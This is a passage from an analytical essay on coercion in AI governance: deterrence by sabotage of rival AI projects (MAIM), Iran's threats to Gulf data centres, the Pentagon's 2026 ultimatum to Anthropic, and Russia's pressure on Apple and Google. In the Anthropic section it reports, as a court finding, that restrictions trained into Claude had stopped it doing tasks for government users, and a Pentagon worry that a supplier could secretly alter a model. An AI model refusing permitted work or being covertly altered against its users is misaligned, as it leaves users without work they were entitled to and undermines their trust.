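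- They would allow inspections, so that a rival could tell a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service. AI systems might do the inspecting and report only whether a site was complying.

### When "do not build it" becomes "stop"

Hendrycks and colleagues describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) as deterrence, which is accurate as long as nobody has begun the forbidden activity. If that activity is fully automated AI research, developers can comply while still training and selling models, and their government doesn't have to reverse anything in public. Once thousands of AI systems are designing their successors, the government can comply only by shutting down a working programme. The threat is then a form of compellence, meant to make a state stop something it is already doing. Compellence is usually harder than deterrence because the state that complies is humiliated and loses its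 investment.

Suppose a project would cost a government 20 to build and would be worth 100 if it succeeded, but nothing if a rival successfully sabotaged it. Before spending anything, the government should give up the project if it thinks sabotage has more than an 80 percent chance of working. After it has spent 15 of the 20, it should finish unless it thinks that chance is above 95 percent. If the project were worth 1,000, the government should start it unless it thinks sabotage has more than a 98 percent chance of working.

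A rival might not notice in time that its threat has shifted from deterrence to compellence. AI systems already help to develop new ones, and their share of the work can grow without anyone deciding to automate it completely. A government could warn another state against full automation and learn months later that the automation had already begun, so its warning was a demand to stop.

The demand for inspection is compellent from the start, because it requires a rival to open sites that it now keeps closed. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that a state could obtain inspections by threatening sabotage.

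Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, suggest that if a rival is already racing, other states should gradually increase pressure on it to show their growing alarm and their willingness to go further. This is close to what George and Simons called exemplary force. Hendrycks and Khoja also liken MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but the comparison looks less encouraging after the 2026 war, which has not ended the dispute over Iran's enriched uranium.

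### Whether anyone can see the line

*Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence. The essay comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Three of the conditions concern the line that the rival must not cross. The rival must be unable to get what it wants without crossing the line, the deterrer must be able to tell when the rival has crossed it, and both must understand where it is. The other four concern the deterrer's ability to act, its will to act, the size of the threatened loss, and whether the rival weighs gains and losses. The essay concludes that the proposal has most trouble meeting the three conditions about the line.

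On this argument, automated research is a poor red line because it comes so late that other states would have little time to react. An earlier red line is hard to draw because AI abilities tend to improve together. A model that is better at ordinary programming, for example, is probably also better at AI research. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will do, and they often find ways to make a model more capable after training it. A foreign intelligence service would have to make these judgments from outside the developer.

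Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrast such threats with nuclear deterrence. Everyone recognises a nuclear missile launch, but a country can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on essential infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test that threshold. Judges enforce laws that rely on undefined words such as "reasonable". Governments could refine the line in talks, and early acts of sabotage would show where it lay. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond.

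A vague threat can discourage extreme acts. The fact that nobody has shut down the American power grid is only weak evidence of this, because rivals may have had other reasons to leave it alone. Vagueness is a bigger problem when the demand is to stop doing something, because a government told to end "destabilising" research can't know how much it has to shut down. For such a demand, a limit on the number of chips working together would be much better than a limit on what an AI system can do.

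The institute's essay also describes a circular problem with demanding inspections. A state cannot credibly threaten to punish what it cannot see, but it needs the threat to obtain the inspections that would let it see. It could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to AI, which the essay describes as apparently unprecedented and likely to meet resistance. Spying may also help. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies need little encouragement to watch rival AI projects, and that security at most laboratories is remarkably lax. A state with partial information from spies could make a fairly believable threat, though it would still make more mistakes than one with inspectors.

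### Whether sabotage would be enough

Strategists distinguish deterrence by punishment, which threatens to make an action painful, from deterrence by denial, which threatens to make it fail. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies mainly on denial. The policy researcher Iskander Rehman and his colleagues object that this gives a rival little reason to hold back, because stopping means giving up its programme, which is the most it could lose to sabotage if it continued.

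A state that expects to lose its AI programme to sabotage would rather give it up before paying for it, so a threat of sabotage can make the state restrain its developers, but only if the sabotage is very likely to work. MIRI doubts that it would be, since developers can restart damaged training from a saved version and could probably interrupt an attack on their machines before it spread to all of them. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, affected only about 11 percent of those it might have reached. In exercises where players acted as the American and Chinese governments, they often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both projects continued more slowly. The essay describing these exercises acknowledges that a few games are weak evidence about real governments.

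Wildeford and Delaney add that a country could rebuild its data centres or spread the work among many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the most advanced AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings that are very hard to hide. They also argue that the supply chain for advanced chips is fragile enough for powerful states to block it for months or years. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and say it might be sabotaged during construction.

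The disagreement is partly about how much delay is worth. Hendrycks and Khoja want to postpone superintelligence for some years while governments develop ways to check on each other, so sabotage doesn't have to work permanently. They also argue that the threat is useful against a state that keeps racing, because that state would have to spend money on protection and might avoid the most alarming methods. This is a reasonable case for using sabotage to buy time, but a much weaker case for using it to coerce, because a rival that expects only delay may prefer to continue.

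### Whether a state would risk war

An attack on another country's AI project could provoke retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack, so China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Governments also regard training an AI system as normal business and bombing a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect these attitudes to change as officials come to understand the danger, and remark that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

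Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into three claims and gives each a probability. Delaney assumes the United States is ahead and China is making the threat, but says the roles could be reversed.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | about 70% |
| If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
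| If both are true, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25 percent. They are personal judgements, but separating the claims shows where people disagree. Someone who thinks China's nuclear weapons would still protect it from a country with superintelligence would doubt the first claim. Someone who thinks China would expect to catch up quickly by copying or stealing American models would doubt the second. Someone who thinks Washington would treat Chinese warnings as bluffs, as it often has before, would doubt the third.

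The figure may understate how well threats could work. Delaney counts the second claim as true only if China attacks and causes a delay, but the most successful threat would never have to be carried out. He does recognise that the United States might choose not to race if it expected to be attacked and to back down.

The record of nuclear crises gives some support to both sides. The states that made coercive threats in those crises seldom had enough at stake to justify the risk. If China's leaders believed that American superintelligence would end their rule, they would have far more at stake than most of those states did. But they would have to form that belief about a technology whose effects nobody has seen, and act on it before they could be sure.

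### Could Washington or Beijing deliver restraint?

Most of this debate treats each country as a single decision-maker. Delaney calls that "somewhat accurate" for China but admits that independent companies make many of the important decisions in the United States. He expects Washington to become more involved if China starts to attack. Even so, a threat of sabotage influences a government only if it thinks it could make its developers stop, because the coercer's leverage scales with the government's chance of stopping them.

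The United States has strong powers over chip exports and weaker ones over what an American company does with chips it already owns. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law meant mainly to direct industrial production, to require companies to report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Neither the Defense Production Act nor the emergency law presidents use for sanctions clearly allows a president to order an American laboratory to stop training.

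A president who tried to restrain AI developers without authority from Congress could lose in court. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without it, even though American troops were fighting in Korea and a strike threatened production. Companies might also argue that publishing a model is a form of speech. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 shows that an AI company may be willing to sue the government.

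Congress could remove much of this doubt but hasn't. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits and pause advanced AI development. The bill is far-reaching, as Reason reported in November, and has not become law. Local voters have been more willing to act. In the November elections they supported 40 of 41 local measures to restrict AI data centres (Landymore, 2026, *Local Americans Beg Iran to Blow Up the Data Centers*). Such measures can stop a company from building in one town, but it can usually build in another.

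China's leaders face fewer formal obstacles, because neither the courts nor the national legislature blocks the Communist Party leadership's decisions. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market launch of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public and exempt research that a company keeps to itself. But the government could extend the rules far more easily than Washington could pass a law.

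Issuing an order is easier than enforcing it, even in China. In 2021 Beijing told local authorities to close bitcoin mines, which, like AI data centres, are buildings full of specialised chips that use a lot of electricity. Researchers at the University of Cambridge recorded China's share of worldwide mining falling to zero that July and returning to above 20 percent by September. They concluded that many miners had probably kept working in secret. A large AI training site would be harder to hide than a bitcoin mine, but local officials who had attracted the investment might be just as reluctant to close it.

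Chinese AI companies have some independence from the state. A private hedge fund financed DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese developers, and companies such as Alibaba have their own investors and compete fiercely. The Communist Party has committees inside many firms and can punish their executives, so firms are unlikely to defy restrictions openly. They are more likely to evade them quietly or describe restricted research as something else.

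Each government would probably overestimate the other's control over its AI developers. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated the achievements of Google DeepMind, a private company's laboratory, as part of American state power. Americans can just as easily assume that Beijing directs everything a Chinese firm does. If a company broke an agreement against its government's wishes, the other side might punish the government for a deliberate breach. American courts, journalists and employees would make it somewhat easier for outsiders to see that Washington had tried to stop the company. Beijing could act faster but would find it harder to prove to outsiders that it had tried.

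Neither the American nor the Chinese government could meet a demand to withdraw AI models that have already been published. Companies in both countries have released weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download, and neither a court nor the Communist Party can collect the copies people have saved around the world. The American government faced a similar problem in 1979, when it persuaded a judge to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, then dropped the case once another paper had published similar information. A coercer that included the withdrawal of published weights in an all-or-nothing demand would have no leverage, because the target could not fully comply.

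What a government could deliver therefore depends on what the coercer asks for.

| Demand | Could outsiders check? | Could the government deliver? |
|---|---|---|
| Open the largest data centres to inspectors | Yes, because such sites are hard to hide | Beijing by order; Washington with the owners' consent or a new law |
| Stop training above a set amount of computing | Fairly well, if inspectors can monitor the chips | Beijing mostly; Washington probably only if Congress acts |
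| Keep AI systems from doing AI research on their own | Poorly, because it resembles ordinary programming | Doubtful in both countries, since officials would rely on what companies told them |
| Withdraw published models | No | No |

Both governments appear able to meet the two demands that outsiders could check. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, and they need chips, electricity and buildings that a determined state can find. Washington's authority over its companies is less certain than Beijing's. The larger obstacle is that neither government wants to stop its own companies while the other country's continue.

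### What each side would have to promise

A state that threatened sabotage would have to assure its rival that halting AI development would leave it safe. If China threatened American laboratories while continuing to advance its own, American leaders could expect compliance to leave them weaker. Delaney thinks that if China were frightened enough to attack, it would probably also agree to limit its own development, which would make the United States more likely to back down.

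Patell and Guest ask how the United States, if it were likely to get powerful AI first, could convincingly promise rivals that it would not use the technology to threaten their survival. They call this strategy restraint. If it worked, rivals would have less reason to make threats. Hendrycks and Khoja had written that states cannot trust a rival not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja had not considered how a country might deliberately earn that trust.

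It would be difficult for a state to promise credibly that it won't use AI to dominate others. A country with overwhelming power could ignore penalties that would restrain it today, and its leaders or their aims might change once dominance became possible. Ordinary costly signals work badly under these conditions. Suppose avoiding an attack by China is worth 50 to the United States, and an aggressive American government would later gain another 200 by using its AI to dominate China. A government that sincerely wanted peace would spend up to 50 on a signal of restraint. An aggressive one would spend the same amount, because it has even more to gain from avoiding an attack, so China would learn nothing from the spending.

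A penalty that the United States would suffer only if it broke its promise would work better, but in this example it would have to be larger than 200. Public anger is unlikely to be enough, since American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. Patell and Guest therefore suggest that the United States place something valuable in escrow. It might keep a large number of AI chips in a country it doesn't control, and use them remotely for as long as it kept its word. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. But a country made far richer by AI might not mind losing the chips, and one with far better weapons might take them back.

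They also describe more conventional steps. AI companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that guide their models' behaviour. Congress could insist on being consulted before a first strike, and narrow the exceptions that let presidents delay telling it about covert operations. The wording would matter, since one earlier bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week. That definition might not cover a quick attack by AI-controlled weapons. Such reforms would not stop a determined president, but they would give others a chance to object.

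None of these steps would fully reassure a rival that was certain the United States could and would dominate it. Patell and Guest think real rivals will be much less certain, so modest evidence of restraint might be enough to keep them from attacking. This is the strongest part of their case. It also means that restraint works best early, when the danger still looks remote and governments have the least reason to adopt it.

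### Enforcing an agreement not to build superintelligence

*Refining MAIM* proposes moving the line back to something outsiders can observe, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later turned this idea into a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and monitored those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Members would keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s at declared sites open to inspection. They would also ban research that could lead to superintelligence or help people evade the limits.

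These limits are precise, but they are compellent from the first day because companies would have to abandon most of their plans for new models, though they could keep using existing ones. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, with about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is twenty times the ceiling.

Under the draft treaty, members would direct threats mainly at states that broke the rules or refused to join. They could start with economic pressure and escalate as far as attacks on AI facilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, had argued in Time in 2023 that countries in such an agreement should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. Hendrycks and his co-authors disagree with the institute about deterrence, but like the institute they reject a voluntary moratorium, because they expect states to cheat without a threat of force.

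Such an agreement would solve some of MAIM's problems. Inspectors could confirm that a state had complied, which would make it safer to stop. Each member would also pass its own laws, so Washington would no longer depend on old emergency powers. But the low limit would make enforcement much harder. Sixteen advanced chips fit in a couple of server cabinets, so governments would have to find them in universities and small firms as well as in a few enormous data centres. The institute chose a low limit because better methods may soon get more from fewer chips, and a higher limit, though easier to enforce, would protect for a shorter time.

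The ban on research would be even harder to enforce, since researchers can work out ideas on ordinary computers. The draft acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. Until the United States and China both want one, there is no coalition to back a threat against states outside it.

### Iran's threats against data centres in the Gulf

In October 2026 Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, warned that Iran might strike data centres, AI sites and communication cables across the region if heavy fighting resumed, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026). Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV, linked the warning to further American "aggression" in *Inside America’s $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026). In a CNN interview broadcast on 30 November,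 Rezaei said that attacks on data centres being built for AI could cause the "greatest economic crisis of the century". Cook (2026), in *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*, reports that he made this threat conditional on new American strikes.

Rezaei's threat was meant to deter the United States from resuming its attacks, not to change AI policy. He chose AI facilities because American companies have invested heavily in them within reach of Iranian missiles. The demand is very narrow, since President Trump could comply by not ordering further attacks, without needing Congress, the courts or any company to agree.

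Iran's earlier behaviour makes the threat believable. In early March, soon after the war began, drones damaged Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had struck Amazon because it supported the American military. According to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026), Amazon announced in September that it could not recover data stored only in one of its three groups of sites in the Emirates, and its Bahrain operation was effectively offline.

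In July the Guards also claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles, and described the attack as retaliation for an American strike on an unfinished nuclear power plant. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent confirmation, and the site had already been out of service for months. Both episodes fit a promise to hit data centres if the United States attacks. They are weaker evidence that Iran would spare data centres if the United States did not attack, since attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz continued between rounds of fighting.

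The predicted harm is much less believable than the attack. Stephen (2026), in *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare*, points out that Rezaei offered no evidence for a crisis worse than the crash of 1929, that Gulf states can intercept many missiles, and that the International Energy Agency expects the United States to have about half of the world's data centre market by 2030. In an Al Jazeera article republished as Dominican Republic Post's *Iran threatens Gulf data centres* (2026), Andreas Krieg of King's College London took the threat seriously but similarly distinguished Iran's ability to cause serious disruption from an ability to systematically destroy the region's digital infrastructure.

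The threat is credible but gives Iran less leverage than Rezaei claimed. Much of the damage would fall on the Gulf states, which might urge Washington not to attack but might also turn against Iran. Some Americans responded by inviting Iran online to bomb the data centres in their own towns. They were mostly joking, though Landymore connects the jokes to real opposition to data centres.

The March strikes also provide rare evidence of how data centres withstand attack. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that the damaged sites were still offline after six months, which supports the view that data centres are fragile and slow to repair. But Amazon said most of its customers had resumed work in other regions. That outcome looks more like the delay that critics of MAIM expect, although a single enormous training project would be harder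 to move than many customers' ordinary work.

Iran's strikes are weak evidence of whether China would attack an American laboratory in peacetime. Iran was already under attack, and it hit sites in two smaller neighbouring states rather than on American soil.

The Emirates are considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Building underground would be a sensible defence against Iranian drones, but Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to avoid it. A rival watching the construction could not easily tell whether the owners feared Iran or were preparing to build superintelligence out of reach of attack.

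## Ultimatums to AI companies

A government that doubts whether another state can restrain its AI developers can directly threaten the developers, who train the models and sign the contracts.

### Who can say yes, and who can object

A company's chief executive can usually accept terms alone, and can sign in an afternoon what the European Union would need many months to turn into law. But other people can impose consequences for signing or undo the agreement.

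Staff are often the most powerful of the groups that can influence an AI company's response to an ultimatum, because these companies depend on a small number of researchers whom rivals would gladly hire. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google said it would not renew the contract. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within five days after nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave. Investors can withhold money, and other governments can forbid a company to comply, as the EU has done since 1996 with a law that bars European firms from obeying certain American sanctions.

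Courts can also weaken a threat by shortening the punishment. Suppose a penalty would cost a company $6 billion if it lasted a year but only $500 million if a judge suspended it after a month. A company that puts the chance of suspension at 60 percent expects to lose $2.7 billion, less than half of what the government threatened. This protection works only where judges are independent, and it works best against a company's own government.

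### The Pentagon's demand on Anthropic

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, received such an ultimatum from its own government in February 2026. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks a target and attacks it on its own.

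In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He said Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and the company's concerns were "understandable", but other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 pm on Friday 27 February to accept the clause (news reports at the time said 5:01 pm). If it refused, he said, he would immediately designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other federal agency. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

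It was unclear how far the government's powers under the Defense Production Act extended. Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that this depended on what the government was demanding, and that the law's ambiguities helped both sides. An order to deliver the existing Claude on new contract terms would probably be easier to defend than an order to retrain it.

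The Pentagon thought the dispute was about who decides how the military fights. Officials held that the law and elected leaders should set the limits, and that a supplier with its own limits would have a veto over operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, wrote that Anthropic had asked for an approval role. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a December meeting that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned how the military used Claude in one operation, and that the company was using the talks for publicity. Nobody can fully inspect how an AI model works, so in his view the Pentagon would be relying on a hostile supplier not to tamper with the model.

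Anthropic agreed that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. It objected to autonomous weapons because its own testing suggested that Claude could not yet be trusted with them. It was also concerned that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would still allow much of it. Giving up these limits, it said, would erode the company's founding purpose. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 26 February he announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

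### What the government carried out

At 3:47 pm on 27 February, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred the military's contractors, suppliers and partners from any commercial activity with the company. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

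Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal.

| Threat | What the government did | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of Pentagon work | Ordered a phase-out within six months | The Pentagon said in September that it had stopped using Anthropic's products |
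| Supply-chain designation | Designated Anthropic under two separate laws | One court rejected the first designation; another upheld the second |
| Exclusion from other agencies | Ordered all agencies to stop using Claude | A court found the order unlawful |
| Exclusion from the Pentagon's partners | Barred them from all business with Anthropic | The government conceded that no law allowed so broad a ban, but contractors still can't use Claude in their work for the Pentagon |
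| Defense Production Act order | Nothing | Never issued |

The $200 million agreement was a small part of what Anthropic stood to lose. The company estimated that full enforcement would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. 1789 Capital, a venture firm linked to Donald Trump Jr., abandoned an investment worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

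### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued on 9 March. On 26 March, four weeks after the deadline, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the first designation. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, could review the second designation, and in April the court declined to suspend it. In a ruling quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military purchasing during a war. The fighting with Iran had begun the day after Hegseth's deadline. The remaining designation kept contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts, as MeriTalk explained.

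In her final ruling on 27 August, Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given the company no chance to respond first. The government had warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. By August it had dropped that claim, because Anthropic has no access to a model once the military has installed it.

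A month later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. A recent dispute over an operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. In the majority's view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company refused an essential contract term, not because of its opinions on regulating AI.

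The difference comes partly from the two laws. The law before Judge Lin covers sabotage by an "adversary", while the law before the D.C. Circuit covers "any person" who might manipulate a product to disrupt it. But the judges also read the same events differently. The refusals discussed in the California case involved the Centers for Disease Control, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Amodei had also told the Pentagon before the punishment that he had no objection to the operation abroad.

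Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May (Whitford, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*, 2026). Anthropic's lawyer argued at the same hearing that if Claude did not meet the Pentagon's needs, the Pentagon could simply not buy it (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). After the September ruling, CCIA, a technology trade association, warned that more kinds of conduct now count as a supply-chain risk and that contractors can't be sure which (*D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026).

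On 13 October Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, contends that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. The full court had not decided by 20 November. That day Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

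### Why punishment did not bring compliance

Few targets are as able to comply as Anthropic was. The two limits existed only in its contract terms. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on the military's version of Claude and could not see how the Pentagon used it, so Amodei could have met Hegseth's demand by signing the clause he wanted. The D.C. Circuit's point about trained restrictions complicates this a little, because signing the clause would not change how Claude responds to a request.

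It's hard to know how likely the punishment seemed to Amodei on 26 February. After 3 March he could hardly have doubted it, and Anthropic still did not accept the clause, so disbelief can't explain the whole refusal. The threat was real but did not give the Pentagon enough leverage to secure acceptance.

Weak assurance might explain why Anthropic refused. In a filing that summer, the government said it worried that Anthropic could secretly alter a model to fit its own moral views, whatever its contract said. Judge Lin took this as a concession that accepting the clause on 27 February would not have prevented the punishment. If she was right, Anthropic had nothing to gain by giving in.

 

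But government lawyers wrote that filing months later to defend the designation, and other evidence suggests otherwise. Hegseth had presented accepting the clause as the way to avoid punishment, the D.C. Circuit found that refusing it was the reason for the exclusion, and Michael was still trying to close a deal after the designation. Amodei also did not give distrust as his reason for refusing.

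The better explanation is that Anthropic thought agreeing would do it too much harm. It had told employees, customers and investors that these limits were part of why it existed, and a company that drops such a limit under threat can expect more threats. The courts also reduced the harm from refusing, and Anthropic may have expected them to. Its behaviour since September suggests that this was not the whole reason, because it still did not accept the clause after losing in the D.C. Circuit. It can still appeal, though, and the surviving designation does much less damage than Hegseth's original ban would have.

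The government may still have gained influence over other companies. Judge Lin inferred from the public announcements that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for other AI companies and contractors, and trade associations told her that their members feared the same treatment. A government that wants to set an example has more reason to carry out its threat, but also more reason to punish a company that gives in late.

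### A supplier both dangerous and indispensable

In his statement of 26 February, Amodei called two of Hegseth's threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. The argument goes that if the Pentagon needed Claude, it would hesitate to stop using it, so Anthropic could discount the first threat.

Defenders of the ultimatum can reply that Hegseth threatened one punishment or the other, never both. The Pentagon could also consistently value the product and distrust the supplier. A Defense Production Act order would take away the supplier's control over the terms, while a designation would remove the supplier. The government announced the exclusion on the day of the deadline, which supports this reply on credibility. The six-month phase-out suggests that the government needed Claude for a while,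 but it had other companies ready to take over.

The threat to invoke the Defense Production Act had a different weakness. An order would have imposed roughly what Hegseth was asking Anthropic to accept, military use of Claude without the two limits. A company that objects to those uses is little worse off if it is forced to allow them than if it agrees. It may even prefer an order, because it can tell its staff that it never consented and challenge the order in court.

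Mentioning the milder punishment could therefore have reduced the Pentagon's leverage. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a designation would do Anthropic 100 units of harm, and that the company at first saw an 80 percent chance of one if it refused. Its expected loss from refusing would be 80. Suppose the threat of an order then changed its estimate to a 50 percent chance of designation and a 45 percent chance of an order, which would leave it only 10 units worse off than agreeing. The chance of some punishment would rise to 95 percent, but the expected loss would fall to 54.5.

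The contradiction hurt the government most clearly in court. Judge Lin cited the Defense Production Act threat, Michael's email, and the government's later talks with Anthropic about its Mythos model as signs that officials did not really believe the company would sabotage its models. The D.C. Circuit still upheld the other designation, so the inconsistency made the punishment easier to challenge but did not defeat it in every court.

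### Russia's ultimatum to Apple and Google

A foreign government can threaten a company in ways that courts in the company's home country can't undo. In 2021, allies of Alexei Navalny, the imprisoned Russian opposition leader, distributed an app called Smart Voting. It recommended the candidate in each district who seemed most likely to beat the ruling party in that September's parliamentary election. A Russian court had already banned Navalny's organisations as extremist. In August, the internet regulator, Roskomnadzor, told Apple and Google to remove the app from their Russian stores. It threatened fines and said that refusal could count as election interference. Both companies kept the app available.

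Apple and Google removed Alexei Navalny's Smart Voting app from their Russian stores on 17 September 2021, the first day of voting in the parliamentary election. The New York Times reported that day that Russian officials had threatened to prosecute specific Google employees in the country. In March 2022, The Washington Post reported that agents had gone to the home of Google's top executive in Moscow and told her to have the app taken down within 24 hours or go to prison. Google moved her to a hotel under an assumed name, but the agents found her there and repeated the deadline. The app was gone within hours. Apple's main representative in Moscow had a similar experience. Both newspapers relied largely on unnamed sources, but their accounts agree on the threat to local staff.

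Within about a month, the same companies refused a demand backed by fines and then accepted it when officials threatened to imprison their employees. The comparison is imperfect because the election was also approaching and officials were applying other pressure. Still, fines were a small matter for two of the world's richest companies, whereas their executives could not pay to keep an employee out of prison or appeal in time to prevent it.

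Russia's demand was also much easier to meet than Hegseth's. Apple and Google had to remove one app in one country and could restore it later. Removing it hurt their reputations and Navalny's campaign, but it did not change what they sold elsewhere. So Russia's success and the Pentagon's failure don't by themselves show that threats against staff work better than threats against revenue.

Russia wanted to keep its leverage over foreign internet companies, and a law signed in July 2021 required those with more than 500,000 daily users in Russia to open an office there. But this leverage depended on the companies having people and property in Russia. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Google moved most of its employees out of the country, and its Russian subsidiary filed for bankruptcy after the authorities seized its bank account. By October 2024, Russian court fines against Google for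 blocking Russian channels on YouTube had grown to about two undecillion roubles (a 2 followed by 36 zeros), but Google had not restored the channels.

AI companies with offices abroad face the same danger. A company that expects a hostile demand can reduce the danger by keeping staff out of the country or by giving local staff no power over its models. The second precaution would not have helped Google's executive in Moscow, because the agents threatened her to influence people in California.

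### Recalling a model that anyone can download

Some demands would fail against any company, whatever the punishment. The Chinese company Moonshot released its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. The researcher Sebastian Raschka reported that by early December it ranked first among models with public weights on one independent index. If a foreign government, alarmed by what hackers could do with the model, had given Moonshot a week from 5 November to recall it, the company could not have complied, because the weights were already public.

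Moonshot could delete the files from its own pages and ask other sites to do the same, but it could not delete copies on computers it doesn't control, or even find out how many there were. In 2023, Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and someone posted them publicly within about a week. Meta sent takedown notices, but copies kept circulating. Moonshot would have even less chance of withdrawing its model, because it had invited everyone to download it.

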